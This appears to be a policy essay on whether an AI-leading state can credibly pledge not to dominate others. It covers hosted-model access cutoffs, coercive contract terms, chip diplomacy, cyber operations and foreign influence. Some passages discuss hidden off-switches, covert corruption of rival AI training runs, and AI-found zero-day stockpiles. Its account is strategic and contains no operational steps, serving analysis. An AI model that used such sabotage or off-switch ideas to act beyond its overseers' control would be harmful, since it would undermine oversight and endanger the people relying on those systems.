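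Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that on June 26 the government let a group of trusted companies and agencies, all American, use Mythos 5. It lifted the restrictions four days later, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. MLex's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* reports that Anthropic later gave ENISA access to Mythos 5.

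The order was probably not a breach under the coercion reading. Washington did not ask any foreign government to change a policy, so the order was not extortion. It also did not take away a government's control over its own affairs, since the models were new and few ministries could have come to rely on them. The same order would be much harder to excuse if tax offices and hospitals had been using the models for ten years.

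Even a short interruption can do harm, though. GMF's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* argues that such models help defenders only if access is "reliable and uninterrupted". From June 26, selected American organisations could use Mythos 5 to repair their systems, but on July 2 Chatham House reported that Anthropic was still arranging access for international partners. The security reason also became harder to assess when the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the government had been working to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, as Fortune (2026) reported. Those interests include winning trade disputes as well as security.

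### Weaponized interdependence

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how ordinary commerce can give a state this kind of power. Global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, because each new user benefits from joining the hub that others already use. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect").

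Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use for international payments. Banks joined because it was convenient, and nobody had designed the system as a weapon. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's data to trace terrorist funds. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

Hosted AI could develop in the same way. Carnegie Endowment (2025) listed the advantages for Washington of becoming the backbone of the world's AI infrastructure, including greater visibility into AI development and "a lever to deny adversaries access". These correspond to the panopticon and chokepoint effects. Washington could also use that lever against friendly states. Security rules can increase visibility further. Anthropic requires Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days to detect misuse, so a foreign ministry's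 questions would stay on an American company's computers for that time.

A government can promote its technology abroad without intending any of this. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) describes a Trump administration programme to export the whole American AI "stack", from data centres to applications, so that other countries do not turn to rivals. Selling AI is not coercion, so the programme does not break a pledge against coercion, but it steadily increases what the United States could do if it broke that pledge.

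Using a chokepoint gives people a reason to go round it, and it weakens if they can. After the June order, Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department official, predicted that much of the world would come to prefer Chinese downloadable models, "at least on the margin" (Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026)). For models, then, using a chokepoint may partly reduce the power it gives.

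Chips are hard to replace. In a commentary listed in CNAS's *China's AI Rise* (2026), Janet Egan and Michelle Nie recommend restricting chipmaking equipment if Washington wants "lasting leverage", because this limits what China can produce for years. Refusing to sell the equipment takes away nothing China already has, but it keeps China from making the chips it would need to withstand a later threat to cut off its supply.

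### One model, four contracts

Much depends on the terms and their timing, as an invented example shows. A country wants a hosted model from the AI-leading state for its tax office, hospitals and cyber-defence teams. The model would save it $3 billion a year and cost $1 billion, a net gain of $2 billion. If the country never signs, its position doesn't change. If it signs, then five years later it has scrapped its old software and let its specialists go. Losing the model at that point would leave it $5 billion worse off in the first year than if it had never signed, because of uncollected taxes and emergency repairs.

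The leader's government decides which of four contracts its company may offer. The table gives the results in billions of dollars a year, assuming the country looks only one year ahead.

| What the country must do | Cost of the condition | Result if it accepts | Its choice at signing (refusal: 0) | Its choice at renewal (refusal: −5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the fee | 0 | +2 | Accept | Accept |
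| Also follow security and misuse rules | 0.2 | +1.8 | Accept | Accept |
| Also stop using a rival's AI | 1 | +1 | Accept | Accept |
| Also vote with the leader at the United Nations | 3 | −1 | Refuse | Accept |

At signing, the country would accept any condition that cost it less than $2 billion, but by renewal it would accept one that cost almost $7 billion. A government that looked more than five years ahead might still refuse to trade its vote for access, since the demand would outlast the disruption, but few governments facing an election would find it easy to refuse.

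If the leading state asks only for payment, the agreement is ordinary commerce when it is signed. At renewal, the leading state could raise the fee several-fold and the country would still pay. Most people would call that exploitation rather than coercion, since the country remains free to choose its own policies, but a government that had to close hospitals to pay the fee might disagree. The leading state's purpose would help to settle the question. If it raised the fee to punish the country for a law it disliked, it would in effect be making a demand about the country's policies.

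*Security and misuse rules.* The contract forbids using the model for cyberattacks and requires the country to protect its accounts from theft. Both terms address dangers that the model itself creates, and a country has no right to attack its neighbours' computers anyway, so there is unlikely to be a breach under either test, at signing or at renewal. Rules that also serve another purpose are more disputed. Suppliers want to stop distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. A ban on distillation can keep dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them, but it also protects the leader's companies from competition. American officials accuse Chinese companies of stealing technology this way and have threatened sanctions. China's commerce ministry answered in July 2026 that the charge had no factual or legal basis and was a typical form of "AI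 hegemony", according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026).

*A ban on a rival's AI.* A narrow ban would keep the rival's equipment out of the data centre that handles the model, where it might help spies. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, removed equipment made by China's Huawei as it moved closer to the United States. A broad ban would keep the rival's AI out of every school and ministry, though it is hard to see how a Chinese translation program in a village school threatens the security of an American model. States are ordinarily entitled to choose their own technology partners. If the leader proposes the ban at signing, the country can decline and lose nothing, so on the usual baseline even the broad ban is an offer. If the leader demands it at renewal, it is threatening serious harm to change the country's choice of partners,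 which fits the extortion model. Those who see no breach would answer that the contract has expired.

A demand about how a country votes at the United Nations has nothing to do with any danger from the model. If the leader adds this demand at renewal or in the middle of the contract, it is using the country's dependence to control its foreign policy. This is as clear a case of extortion as AI is likely to provide. People disagree more about the same demand made at signing. Measured against the baseline, it is then an offer, and this country would turn it down. A poorer country with a collapsing health system might accept, and republican theorists would say it was dominated despite its consent. Under the coercion reading, the offer is not a breach, though it would reflect badly on the pledge.

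### The August 2026 letter

A draft American letter resembles the third contract. In 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a non-binding framework for securing supplies of AI models, chips and critical minerals. In June 2026 a wider group of 35 countries signed a looser statement on AI. The next month, 29 governments founded a Chinese-led body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Kazakhstan, which has large mineral reserves, joined both Pax Silica and WAICO.

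On August 14 Michael Martina of Reuters reported that the US State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories, stating that members of Pax Silica could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft did not name China, but an American official told Martina that a country could not credibly be a trusted partner in one technology system while joining a Chinese initiative to advance a competing one. Martina wrote that Washington also hoped to deny China resources for AI that could bring military or economic dominance. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when the government meant to send it.

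Asked about the letter, the Chinese spokesperson Lin Jian said that all countries have the right to choose their partners and that China opposes forcing them to take sides (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on August 19, 2026*, 2026). Li Yong, a trade scholar quoted in *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), called the American tactics coercive.

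In Washington's defence, international groups often require exclusivity. A country that joins the European Union must give up its separate trade agreements, and few people call that coercion. The penalty in the draft was also very small. Countries that chose WAICO would be shut out of the American coalition and its shared investment opportunities, but the reported text did not mention existing chips or models.

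On the other hand, the demand concerns foreign policy, which each state is free to decide, and Kazakhstan had already joined when officials wrote the condition. Whether the condition is coercive depends on what Washington would do to a country that refused. Exclusion from a non-binding framework is probably not severe enough to be coercion. Denying licences for chips that Kazakhstan's supercomputers need would be coercion, or close to it. IntelliNews says such licences could be used for enforcement, but the United States has not publicly threatened to use them that way.

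The leak did not have the effect the drafters wanted. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that WAICO had 38 members by August 19, although some may have decided to join before the leak. Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) reports that Kazakh and Chinese scientists agreed on August 18 to build an AI research platform together. Six days later, an aide to the president of Uzbekistan said that his country, which had joined WAICO, would like access to American technology as well.

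In late October Kazakhstan still belonged to both groups. That month its national telecoms company signed an initial agreement for a data centre with Firebird, an American developer that works with Nvidia. In November an opinion piece, *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Kemelova, 2026), still assumed that both partnerships were in place. Kazakhstan could hold out partly because Washington wants its minerals. A country with nothing the leader needs might have given in to the same letter.

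### Access as a bargaining chip

The United States and China, the two largest AI powers, have openly used technology against each other in trade talks. China used its near-monopoly over critical minerals to retaliate against American tariffs, restricting exports of rare earths. In May 2025 the US government told makers of chip-design software to stop selling to China. It lifted the ban in July as part of a truce in which China agreed to allow more mineral exports. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that month that renewed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China were also part of the deal over rare-earth magnets.

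Each government withdrew something the other depended on and demanded a concession for its return, so both actions fit the extortion model if the harm was severe enough. Each could also claim to be answering the other's pressure, so an observer would have to decide who started it, as in Angola. The deal also weakened the American argument that China must not have these chips for security reasons, because a chip that is too dangerous to sell should still be too dangerous when China offers magnets in exchange. The same doubt applies to the later decision to let Nvidia sell the stronger H200 to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds.

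Early in 2026 the Commerce Department drafted similar demands for allies. Even close allies would have had to invest more in American data centres before they could buy large quantities of AI chips. The department withdrew the draft on March 13 without giving a reason, according to Reuters' *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (2026). A Senate bill introduced in May would instead create a $500 million fund to help subsidise allied governments' purchases of American technology (Reuters' *US lawmakers seek to undercut Chinese AI and tech sales abroad* (2026)), which would count as an offer on almost any baseline.

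The American chip rule of November 2026 is a harder case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires new licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. It also warns that countries that tolerate evasion of the rule may face consequences, including import restrictions.

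Refusing chips to a country that leaks them is closely connected to the danger, but restricting that country's other exports is not. Threatening to restrict those exports would press a foreign government to enforce American policy on its own territory, which international law does not generally oblige it to do. A severe import ban would still fit the extortion model even if its security purpose is sincere.

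### Security, entitlement and dependence

The strongest defence of conditions is that without them the leader would share much less. No responsible government would hand a model that can break into power stations to anyone who asked. China Books Review's *Before parity* proposes letting important Chinese companies have Mythos check their software for flaws, in exchange for Chinese restraint. Anthropic's engineers would run the tests, with a cap on use. Chinese companies would be safer than under a complete refusal, and the United States would not have to hand over the model. A pledge that ruled out conditions would prevent this bargain.

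Defenders add that no state is owed access. Someone else paid to develop the technology, and a country that never receives it is no worse off. This is mostly right, but members of the World Trade Organization generally may not restrict exports to one another, with exceptions that include essential security interests. China brought a complaint against the American chip controls in December 2022. Whether China is owed access therefore depends partly on whether the American security reason is genuine.

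The reply is that dependence changes the effect of a refusal. In the contract example, refusing the country at the start leaves it at zero, while refusing it five years later leaves it $5 billion worse off than if it had never adopted the model. The supplier declines to sell in both cases, but in the second it also uses a weakness that its earlier sales created.

The reply is stronger if the supplier encouraged the dependence. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who announced the 35 signatories, has dismissed efforts to build home-grown AI infrastructure as "backward and counterproductive". A government that urges others to rely on its technology and discourages them from keeping an alternative cannot easily claim later that they were never entitled to it.

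Defenders can answer that buyers could protect themselves by keeping a backup system or running a downloaded model alongside the hosted one. Some developers responded to the August letter by urging countries to depend on neither bloc, advice that The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* calls "easier to say than to fund". A supplier also can't promise to serve a customer unconditionally, because it may discover a danger only after millions of people are using the model.

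A real danger can justify cutting off a country's access to an AI model, even if the country depends on it, though preferably with some warning. It does not justify offering to restore access in return for a vote or a trade concession, because neither makes the model any safer.

It is less clear whether security can justify a hidden off-switch. A secret switch might stop a thief who would have removed one he knew about. But a buyer that wrongly believes it fully controls the system has been misled about its options, which Pettit counts as interference even if the switch is never used. The supplier could avoid this by telling the buyer that a switch exists while keeping secret how it works. Some buyers might refuse the system on those terms, but they are the ones with the most reason to be told.

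## Which cyber operations would break the pledge

A hidden off-switch gives a state power only over technology it has supplied, but a state can gain similar power over other systems by breaking into them. Governments break into computers so often that a pledge treating every intrusion as a breach would be broken immediately.

Ranking operations by what they do to the target is more useful. The table runs from least to most serious and uses both models of coercion, in which a state either backs a demand with harm or takes away another state's control over its own choices.

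| Operation | Extortion model | Control model |
|---|---|---|
| Spying on a government | No breach | No breach |
| Stealing trade secrets for companies | No breach | No breach |
| Placing dormant access in a power grid | No breach until someone uses it as a threat | Disputed |
| Disrupting power, payments or hospitals | Breach, if severe and tied to a demand | Breach, if severe and deliberate |
| Disabling a nuclear deterrent or an AI project | Breach, if tied to a demand | Breach |

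Spying, commercial theft and dormant access all begin when an intruder gets into a network and stays hidden. The victim may discover the intrusion without learning the intruder's purpose.

### Why states tolerate spying

Spying normally leaves the target free to make its own decisions. If a foreign agency reads a trade ministry's emails, the ministry may get a worse deal, but it still decides whether to sign. Spying becomes extortion only if the agency uses what it learns to make a threat, for example by offering to keep a minister's secret in return for a vote.

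Most international lawyers think spying violates the target's domestic law but not international law, according to the law review essay *Did Russian Cyber Interference in the 2016 Election Violate International Law?*. The US Supreme Court seemed to take a different view in 1942, when it upheld the conviction of Nazi agents who had landed in the United States to commit sabotage. The jurist Richard Baxter later argued the Court had confused acts that international law forbids with acts that it merely lets states punish. A state may therefore imprison a captured spy even though the spy's government has broken no international rule.

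Human rights lawyers have challenged this view, because the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects privacy and correspondence. But almost all states spy and rarely call it illegal, so it is hard to argue that customary law forbids it. The US government has also long held that most of the covenant does not apply outside a state's own territory, so it could hardly invoke the covenant against Chinese hackers.

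There is also a practical reason to leave spying out of the pledge. Banning it would take away one of the main ways to check whether a state was keeping the rest of its promise. A rival that fears domination needs to know what the state leading in AI is building, and may not believe what that state says. Mazarr makes the fullest possible knowledge of Chinese AI programmes one of the four parts of his strategy for avoiding war.

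AI could strain states' tolerance of spying, which developed when people had to read whatever intelligence agencies stole, so the agencies had to choose their targets. AI agents could read the files of every ministry in the world at once. A government that always knew the worst terms its partners would accept would do very well in negotiations. Its partners could still walk away, so the government would be superior to them but would not be coercing them.

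### The 2015 commitment on commercial theft

The United States has argued that governments may steal secrets to protect their security but not to help their companies. On September 16, 2015, President Barack Obama called Chinese theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. Nine days later, he and Xi Jinping announced a joint commitment on the issue in Washington.

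The White House fact sheet *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) records that each government promised not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information. The promise covered only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used the same wording in its *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), so the two governments could not later claim to have signed different promises.

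Under the test of intent, the same theft can break the promise or not, depending on its purpose. Suppose hackers working for a government copy the designs of a jet engine. They haven't broken the promise if they want to know how a rival's fighter will perform, but they have if they pass the designs to a manufacturer so that it can sell a cheaper engine. A company that builds both military and civilian engines could use the designs for both, and an outsider would struggle to tell which use the hackers had in mind.

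Xi left out this condition when he described the promise to reporters, in the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). He said that the two governments would not engage in or knowingly support online theft of intellectual property. At the same event, Obama said that the United States did not spy for commercial gain. By that account, the promise required Washington to change very little and did not restrict the rest of its spying.

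The two governments also set up a hotline and a ministerial dialogue. The dialogue was to meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side answered requests for help with malicious cyber activity. The governments did not appoint anyone to decide whether one of them had broken the promise.

The best-known evidence on what happened next is *Redline Drawn* (2016) by FireEye, an American security company. It reviewed 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests, and counted 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them at American organisations and 80 elsewhere. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that breaches by China-based groups had fallen by 90 percent in two years, and that security executives and government advisers thought China seemed to be keeping its word.

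But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit, which may have been an attempt to avoid bad publicity. Thirteen of the groups kept breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016.

American pressure fits the timing of the decline better than the promise does. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for commercial spying, the first such charges against foreign government personnel. In 2015 Obama authorised sanctions for serious cyberattacks, and newspapers reported that his officials were preparing to use them against Chinese companies. This pressure could have caused both the decline and the promise.

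FireEye also gives weight to Xi's reforms. Xi was bringing military hackers under central control and punishing officials who used state resources for their own purposes. This may have ended some theft that Beijing had never ordered. Public exposure could have mattered too, since FireEye and others had published detailed accounts of Chinese operations from early 2013. Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016) raised the possibility that the hackers had got better at avoiding detection. FireEye could see only what its own services and products detected, so its figures cannot rule this out.

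The figures count break-ins, but the promise depends on intent, so they also do not show how many times anyone broke it. FireEye says the targets and the stolen data usually show whether hackers are after state secrets or commercial ones. But one group collected data about navigation software, which has both military and commercial uses, from an American technology company. In such cases, FireEye cannot be sure of the purpose unless it knows who finally uses the data.

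The US Trade Representative nevertheless alleged violations in the spring of 2018, in a report that prepared the way for tariffs on Chinese goods. That July the State Department said only that it was "monitoring" China's compliance, according to Mitchell (2018), *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*. In November the Trade Representative said that Chinese cyberattacks on American companies were growing more frequent and more sophisticated. China's foreign ministry responded by citing a white paper in which the government said it firmly protected intellectual property, according to IndustryWeek's *US Accuses China of Continuing IP Theft*.

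The most detailed charge came in December 2018, when the Justice Department indicted two alleged members of a group called APT10. The department said the group had hacked computers in at least a dozen countries and given China's intelligence service access to sensitive business information. The targets included companies in biotechnology, mining and consumer electronics. In *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, Rosenstein said this activity violated the 2015 commitment. SecurityWeek reported that Britain also accused China of breaking promises to London and the G20 group of large economies.

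Theft from a mining company is better evidence of commercial intent than theft from a defence contractor, but it is still indirect, because an intelligence service might want to know about a country's mineral supplies for strategic reasons.

The commitment still worked better than the promises of 1972 in one respect, because the two governments did not dispute what it meant. They disagreed about what China had done and why, but China did not reply that stealing trade secrets for its companies was allowed.

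### Dormant access and Volt Typhoon

Dormant access is the hardest operation to classify because it looks like spying but also lets the intruder do serious harm later. The best-known case is Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a hacking group it publicly linked to the Chinese state in May 2023.

In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI said that the group had broken into American communications, energy, transport and water networks, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The hackers mostly used administrative tools already on the computers, so they left little malware to find. The agencies said the choice of targets did not fit ordinary spying, and concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt services during a major crisis or a war with the United States.

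China's government denied this. In April 2024 its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center said Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware group. It accused American agencies and security companies of inventing the link to Beijing to get more money from Congress.

A year later The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had indirectly admitted responsibility at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024. The Americans present took their remarks as a warning about US support for Taiwan.

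Hidden access cannot be used to extort a government that does not know about it. If that report is right, Chinese officials hinted at the meeting that the access was connected with Taiwan, and from then on it could work as a veiled threat against American foreign policy. Beijing would answer that Taiwan is an internal Chinese matter in which the United States has no right to interfere.

Under the control model, the dispute is over whether dormant malware in another state's power grid breaks the pledge before anyone threatens to use it. The target government still runs the grid. But the malware is already inside its equipment, which makes it more like explosives hidden under a neighbour's bridge than a missile aimed at a power station from its owner's territory. The missile gives one state the ability to harm another without being an intervention. Most governments would treat the explosives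 as an attack in preparation, even if the state that planted them promised never to set them off.

That comparison supports counting dormant access as a breach. But it is hard to prove that an intruder in a power company's network is preparing an attack rather than gathering information. A pledge could avoid the question by forbidding secret access to the systems that control power, water and hospitals, whatever its purpose. Spies would lose little intelligence, because control systems such as those for water pumps contain few state secrets.

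Such a rule would also bind the United States. The New York Times reported in 2019 that American officials had placed potentially crippling code inside Russia's power grid, though President Trump denied the report. A state that leads in AI would have to give up more than others, because its AI agents could maintain access to thousands of networks that human hackers wouldn't have time to manage.

### Disruption and attacks on a deterrent

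Once an intruder switches something off, the victim no longer has to guess at the danger, and the main question is how severe the disruption is. In December 2015 hackers cut power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours, and the Ukrainian government blamed Russia. No one made a demand, so the attack was not extortion. Whether it took away Ukraine's control over its own affairs is debatable, since engineers soon restored power by hand.

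A longer attack, or one on a government function, would be a clearer breach. Governments agree more easily that crippling a country's pandemic response is coercive than they do about a minor intrusion into its health service. AI could make widespread disruption easier by attacking many systems at once and changing its methods as defenders respond.

Disabling a nuclear deterrent ranks highest because the deterrent is often the only way to punish an AI-leading state for abusing its power. A state that secretly disabled another's missile launch systems would not need to threaten it. The victim might go on making decisions without knowing that it could no longer defend them. Even spying on these systems is dangerous, because their owner could mistake it for preparation to disable them and launch its missiles while it still can.

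### Threats to sabotage AI projects

An AI project is another source of future power that a rival might want to disable. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the leading powers will threaten to disable each other's AI projects, and that this threat can keep the peace. It calls the result mutual assured AI malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

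The argument starts from two dangers. A state racing to build superintelligence might lose control of it, which would threaten everyone. Or it might keep control and gain a "strategic monopoly", meaning enough power to upset the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to its will. Either outcome threatens a rival's survival, so the rival will act before the project is finished. If every government expects this, none will try.

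The rival can choose from a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

- *Espionage.* It finds out what the project is doing and where.
- *Covert sabotage.* Insiders corrupt the training data, or hackers quietly degrade the training so that the finished model performs poorly.
- *Open cyberattack.* Hackers visibly disable a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant.
- *Physical attack.* Missiles or other weapons hit the data centre, although the strategy's proponents think this would probably be unnecessary.
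- *Wider hostilities.* The rival threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

Everything above espionage on this ladder can be coercive, but not always under the same model of coercion. No general rule of international law stops a state from training a powerful AI system, so the state is free to choose whether to do so. Threatening sabotage unless it stops fits the extortion model. Covert sabotage takes the choice away without making a demand, so it fits only the control model.

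It is harder to say whether a state could still be permitted to respond to the danger of domination with sabotage. A state may use force in self-defence against an armed attack, but training a model is not an armed attack. A state may also take countermeasures, but only against a state that has already broken the law.

A broader pledge could give rivals more legal grounds for sabotage. Suppose the AI-leading state had made a legally binding promise not to seek a decisive strategic advantage, and was plainly building one. Rivals who demanded that it stop would be asking only for what it already owed, and sabotage without force might qualify as a lawful countermeasure. If the state had promised only not to coerce others, training the model would not break the pledge, and rivals could not use a broken promise to justify sabotage.

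Republican theory gives some support to the saboteur, because the AI-leading state has less unchecked power if others can punish it by credibly threatening sabotage. But the saboteur's own power is also unchecked. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect to lose its project if any rival believes the risk is unacceptable, so the outcome depends on a rival's private judgement.

Who is threatening whom also matters. A weaker state that threatens to sabotage the leader is trying to avoid domination, even if its methods are unlawful. If the leader sabotaged a weaker state's project to stay ahead, it would be using its superior AI to keep others from ever catching up, which would be among the clearest breaches of a non-domination pledge. CNAS's advice that Washington rehearse ways to stop China from developing AGI would be very hard to reconcile with such a pledge.

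Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND object that the threat is not believable, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. This objection is strong for threats of physical attack but weaker for covert sabotage, which might need only one well-placed insider.

Their objection about timing applies to every step above espionage. There is no obvious threshold at which a project becomes dangerous enough to attack, and intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. A state that finished its project first might be able to block an attack. Each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", ready to strike over evidence it might have misread.

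Secrecy creates another problem for the strategy. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training results are hard to predict even without bugs, which helps conceal an attack. But a government that attributes a sabotaged training run to bad luck learns nothing about its rival's resolve. It could just as easily mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage.

The two sides also draw opposite lessons from the Cold War. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to stay vulnerable by agreeing not to fortify their data centres, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972. Mazarr replies that peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack rather than on a constant threat to strike first. He would disperse and protect AI projects so that nobody could disable them.

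Mazarr's argument seems stronger if AI advances gradually, because then no single project is worth a war. If one project could bring overwhelming power within weeks, the weaker side would find it much harder to promise not to sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the threat of sabotage to bargain for inspections, which fits better with a pledge. A rival that could inspect a data centre would have less need to attack it.

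### Stocks of undisclosed flaws

Hendrycks and colleagues write that spying on most AI companies would take only one undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or in the messaging service Slack. Such a flaw is called a zero-day because the software's maker has had no days to fix it. A state that knows of many zero-days has the means to carry out every operation in the ranking, even if it has not yet done so.

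AI has made these flaws much easier to find. In April 2026 Anthropic said that Mythos had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. More than 99 percent of the flaws were still unrepaired then. Anthropic was looking for flaws to get them fixed, but a government with a similar model could keep the ones it found secret.

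AI also changes how long a secret flaw stays useful. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-days. They estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7 percent of such a stock in a year. At that rate, a state with 1,000 flaws would still have about 840 after three years. If rivals used AI to find half of the remaining flaws each year and had them repaired, the state would have only 125 left. A large stock is most valuable to a state whose AI is far ahead, because nobody else can find the same flaws.

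Holding such a stock breaks the pledge under the power reading, since it lets one state enter other countries' systems whenever it likes. It is not coercion under either model, because the state has made no demand and has taken no control from anyone.

Governments have often had a selfish reason to disclose software flaws, because their own citizens use the same software. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years, and thieves stole its tool for exploiting the flaw. In May 2017 other hackers used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals and computers in about 150 countries. The NSA was careless and was not trying to dominate anyone, but the foreign victims had no say in its decision to keep the flaw secret.

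A state that leads in AI may feel this pressure less, because its AI could watch domestic networks for anyone trying to use the flaw while other countries remained exposed. Selected American organisations had a similar advantage in June, when they regained access to Mythos 5 before foreign ones did. That delay was short and was for security reasons, so calling it hoarding would be unfair. Such an arrangement would be harder to defend if a government kept it going for years.

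Slow disclosure can also be responsible. If a state publishes a flaw before a repair exists, criminals can use it. Thousands of reports at once can also overwhelm software maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Whether a delay is caution or hoarding depends mainly on who learns of the flaw in the meantime. A state gives up its advantage if it promptly tells the software's maker and waits for a repair before publishing, but not if it tells only its own spies.

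Current rules let governments decide whether to disclose a security flaw or keep it secret, and neither the United States nor China gives other countries a say. In the United States, officials from several agencies decide case by case. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to a government ministry within 48 hours, and Western researchers say the ministry shares them with the intelligence services.

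A state could promise to report every flaw it found in hospital, water or nuclear safety systems to their makers within a fixed time. This promise would govern what the state does and also reduce its power, but outsiders would find it very hard to know whether the state had reported everything.

A state can also use its stock of flaws for extortion. Suppose the AI-leading state finds a serious flaw in a neighbour's power grid and offers to reveal it in return for a change in tax policy. Compared with having a flaw it didn't know about, the neighbour is no worse off if it refuses, so this is an offer. If the leader also hints that criminals might learn of the flaw, it is threatening to make the neighbour worse off, which is extortion.

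## When influence on another country's opinion becomes domination

Changing the vote count in another country's election is coercion under the control model. A foreign state can also try to get the result it wants by changing what voters think. The voters still make a choice, though it may be based on false beliefs.

Suppose the AI-leading state wants a neighbour to reject a defence treaty in a referendum. It could act in four ways:

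- *Open persuasion.* Its ambassador and its state broadcaster argue against the treaty in their own names.
- *Covert persuasion.* It runs thousands of AI accounts that pose as local citizens. Everything they write about the treaty may be true.
- *Deception.* It publishes a forged annex that would allow nuclear weapons into the country. It can do this openly or covertly.
- *Interference with voting.* It deletes names from the electoral roll, alters the count, or sends the treaty's supporters the wrong polling date.

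Interference with voting is the easiest kind of influence to judge. According to *Did Russian Cyber Interference in the 2016 Election Violate International Law?*, everyone agrees that tampering with ballots would be unlawful. Counting votes is a government's job, and a state that usurps another government's functions breaks international law even if it coerces nobody.

### Why influence fits the law of coercion badly

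In 2016 Russian hackers stole emails from the Democratic National Committee, which were then published during the American presidential campaign. According to the same essay, American voters were not victims of extortion, because they faced no penalty for choosing Hillary Clinton. Clinton would have been the target of coercion if Russia had offered to stop the leaks in return for a softer policy, but it is unclear whether Russia made any such threat. The essay concludes that the operation was corrosive to democracy but that it is "genuinely unclear" whether it was coercive.

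The leaks fit the control model no better, because Americans who read the emails could weigh them, look for replies and vote as they liked.

The essay proposes relying instead on self-determination, the right of a people to decide its own political future. On this view, Russia wronged the American people by putting its own will in place of theirs. This wrong is hard to prove, because an election result is normally the best evidence of what a people wants. Someone would have to show how the vote would have gone without the leaks.

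Another advantage of self-determination, according to the essay, is that it distinguishes interference that frustrates democracy from interference that supports it. A pledge based on that distinction would let Washington try to sway Chinese public opinion in the name of democracy, so it would do little to reassure Beijing.

### Covert manipulation as a loss of control

The argument for treating manipulation as a loss of control compares it to fraud. If a seller forges a company's accounts, the buyer still chooses to buy the company, but a court can cancel the sale. Likewise, people who reject a treaty because of a forged annex have voted on terms the treaty doesn't contain. Pettit's definition of interference covers this kind of deception because it includes misrepresenting someone's options.

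Covert persuasion with true arguments is a weaker case, because it misleads people only about who is speaking. But people use that information. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison had 2,144 Americans discuss economic policy with ChatGPT. ChatGPT was less persuasive when the researchers had first warned people that it was biased towards the opposing party. A state that hides behind false accounts takes away this defence and also misleads people about how many of their fellow citizens hold a view.

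The objection to a rule against manipulating opinion is that it could cover much of ordinary foreign policy. The United States broadcasts to the world through Voice of America, and South Korea has used loudspeakers to broadcast into North Korea. Diplomats everywhere present facts selectively. The Tallinn Manual, a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, does not treat propaganda by itself as unlawful intervention.

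Support for dissidents is more contested. Wu (2023) argues in *Challenging Paternalistic Interference* that the law should restrict even well-meant interference, because powerful states can use noble aims as a pretext and because interference deprives a political community of its autonomy. Wu's examples include American democracy promotion, which costs an estimated $2.8 billion a year, and $2 million that a US agency prepared to help Hong Kong protesters evade surveillance. China called American support for the protesters a "serious intervention" in its affairs.

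Secrecy does not separate good support from bad either. The CIA secretly paid for Radio Free Europe until the early 1970s, and a dissident who must declare foreign help may go to prison for it. If the pledge forbade all concealment, it would forbid such help too. A narrower rule against impersonation would let a state keep its partners' names secret but forbid it from inventing citizens.

### Experiments on AI persuasion

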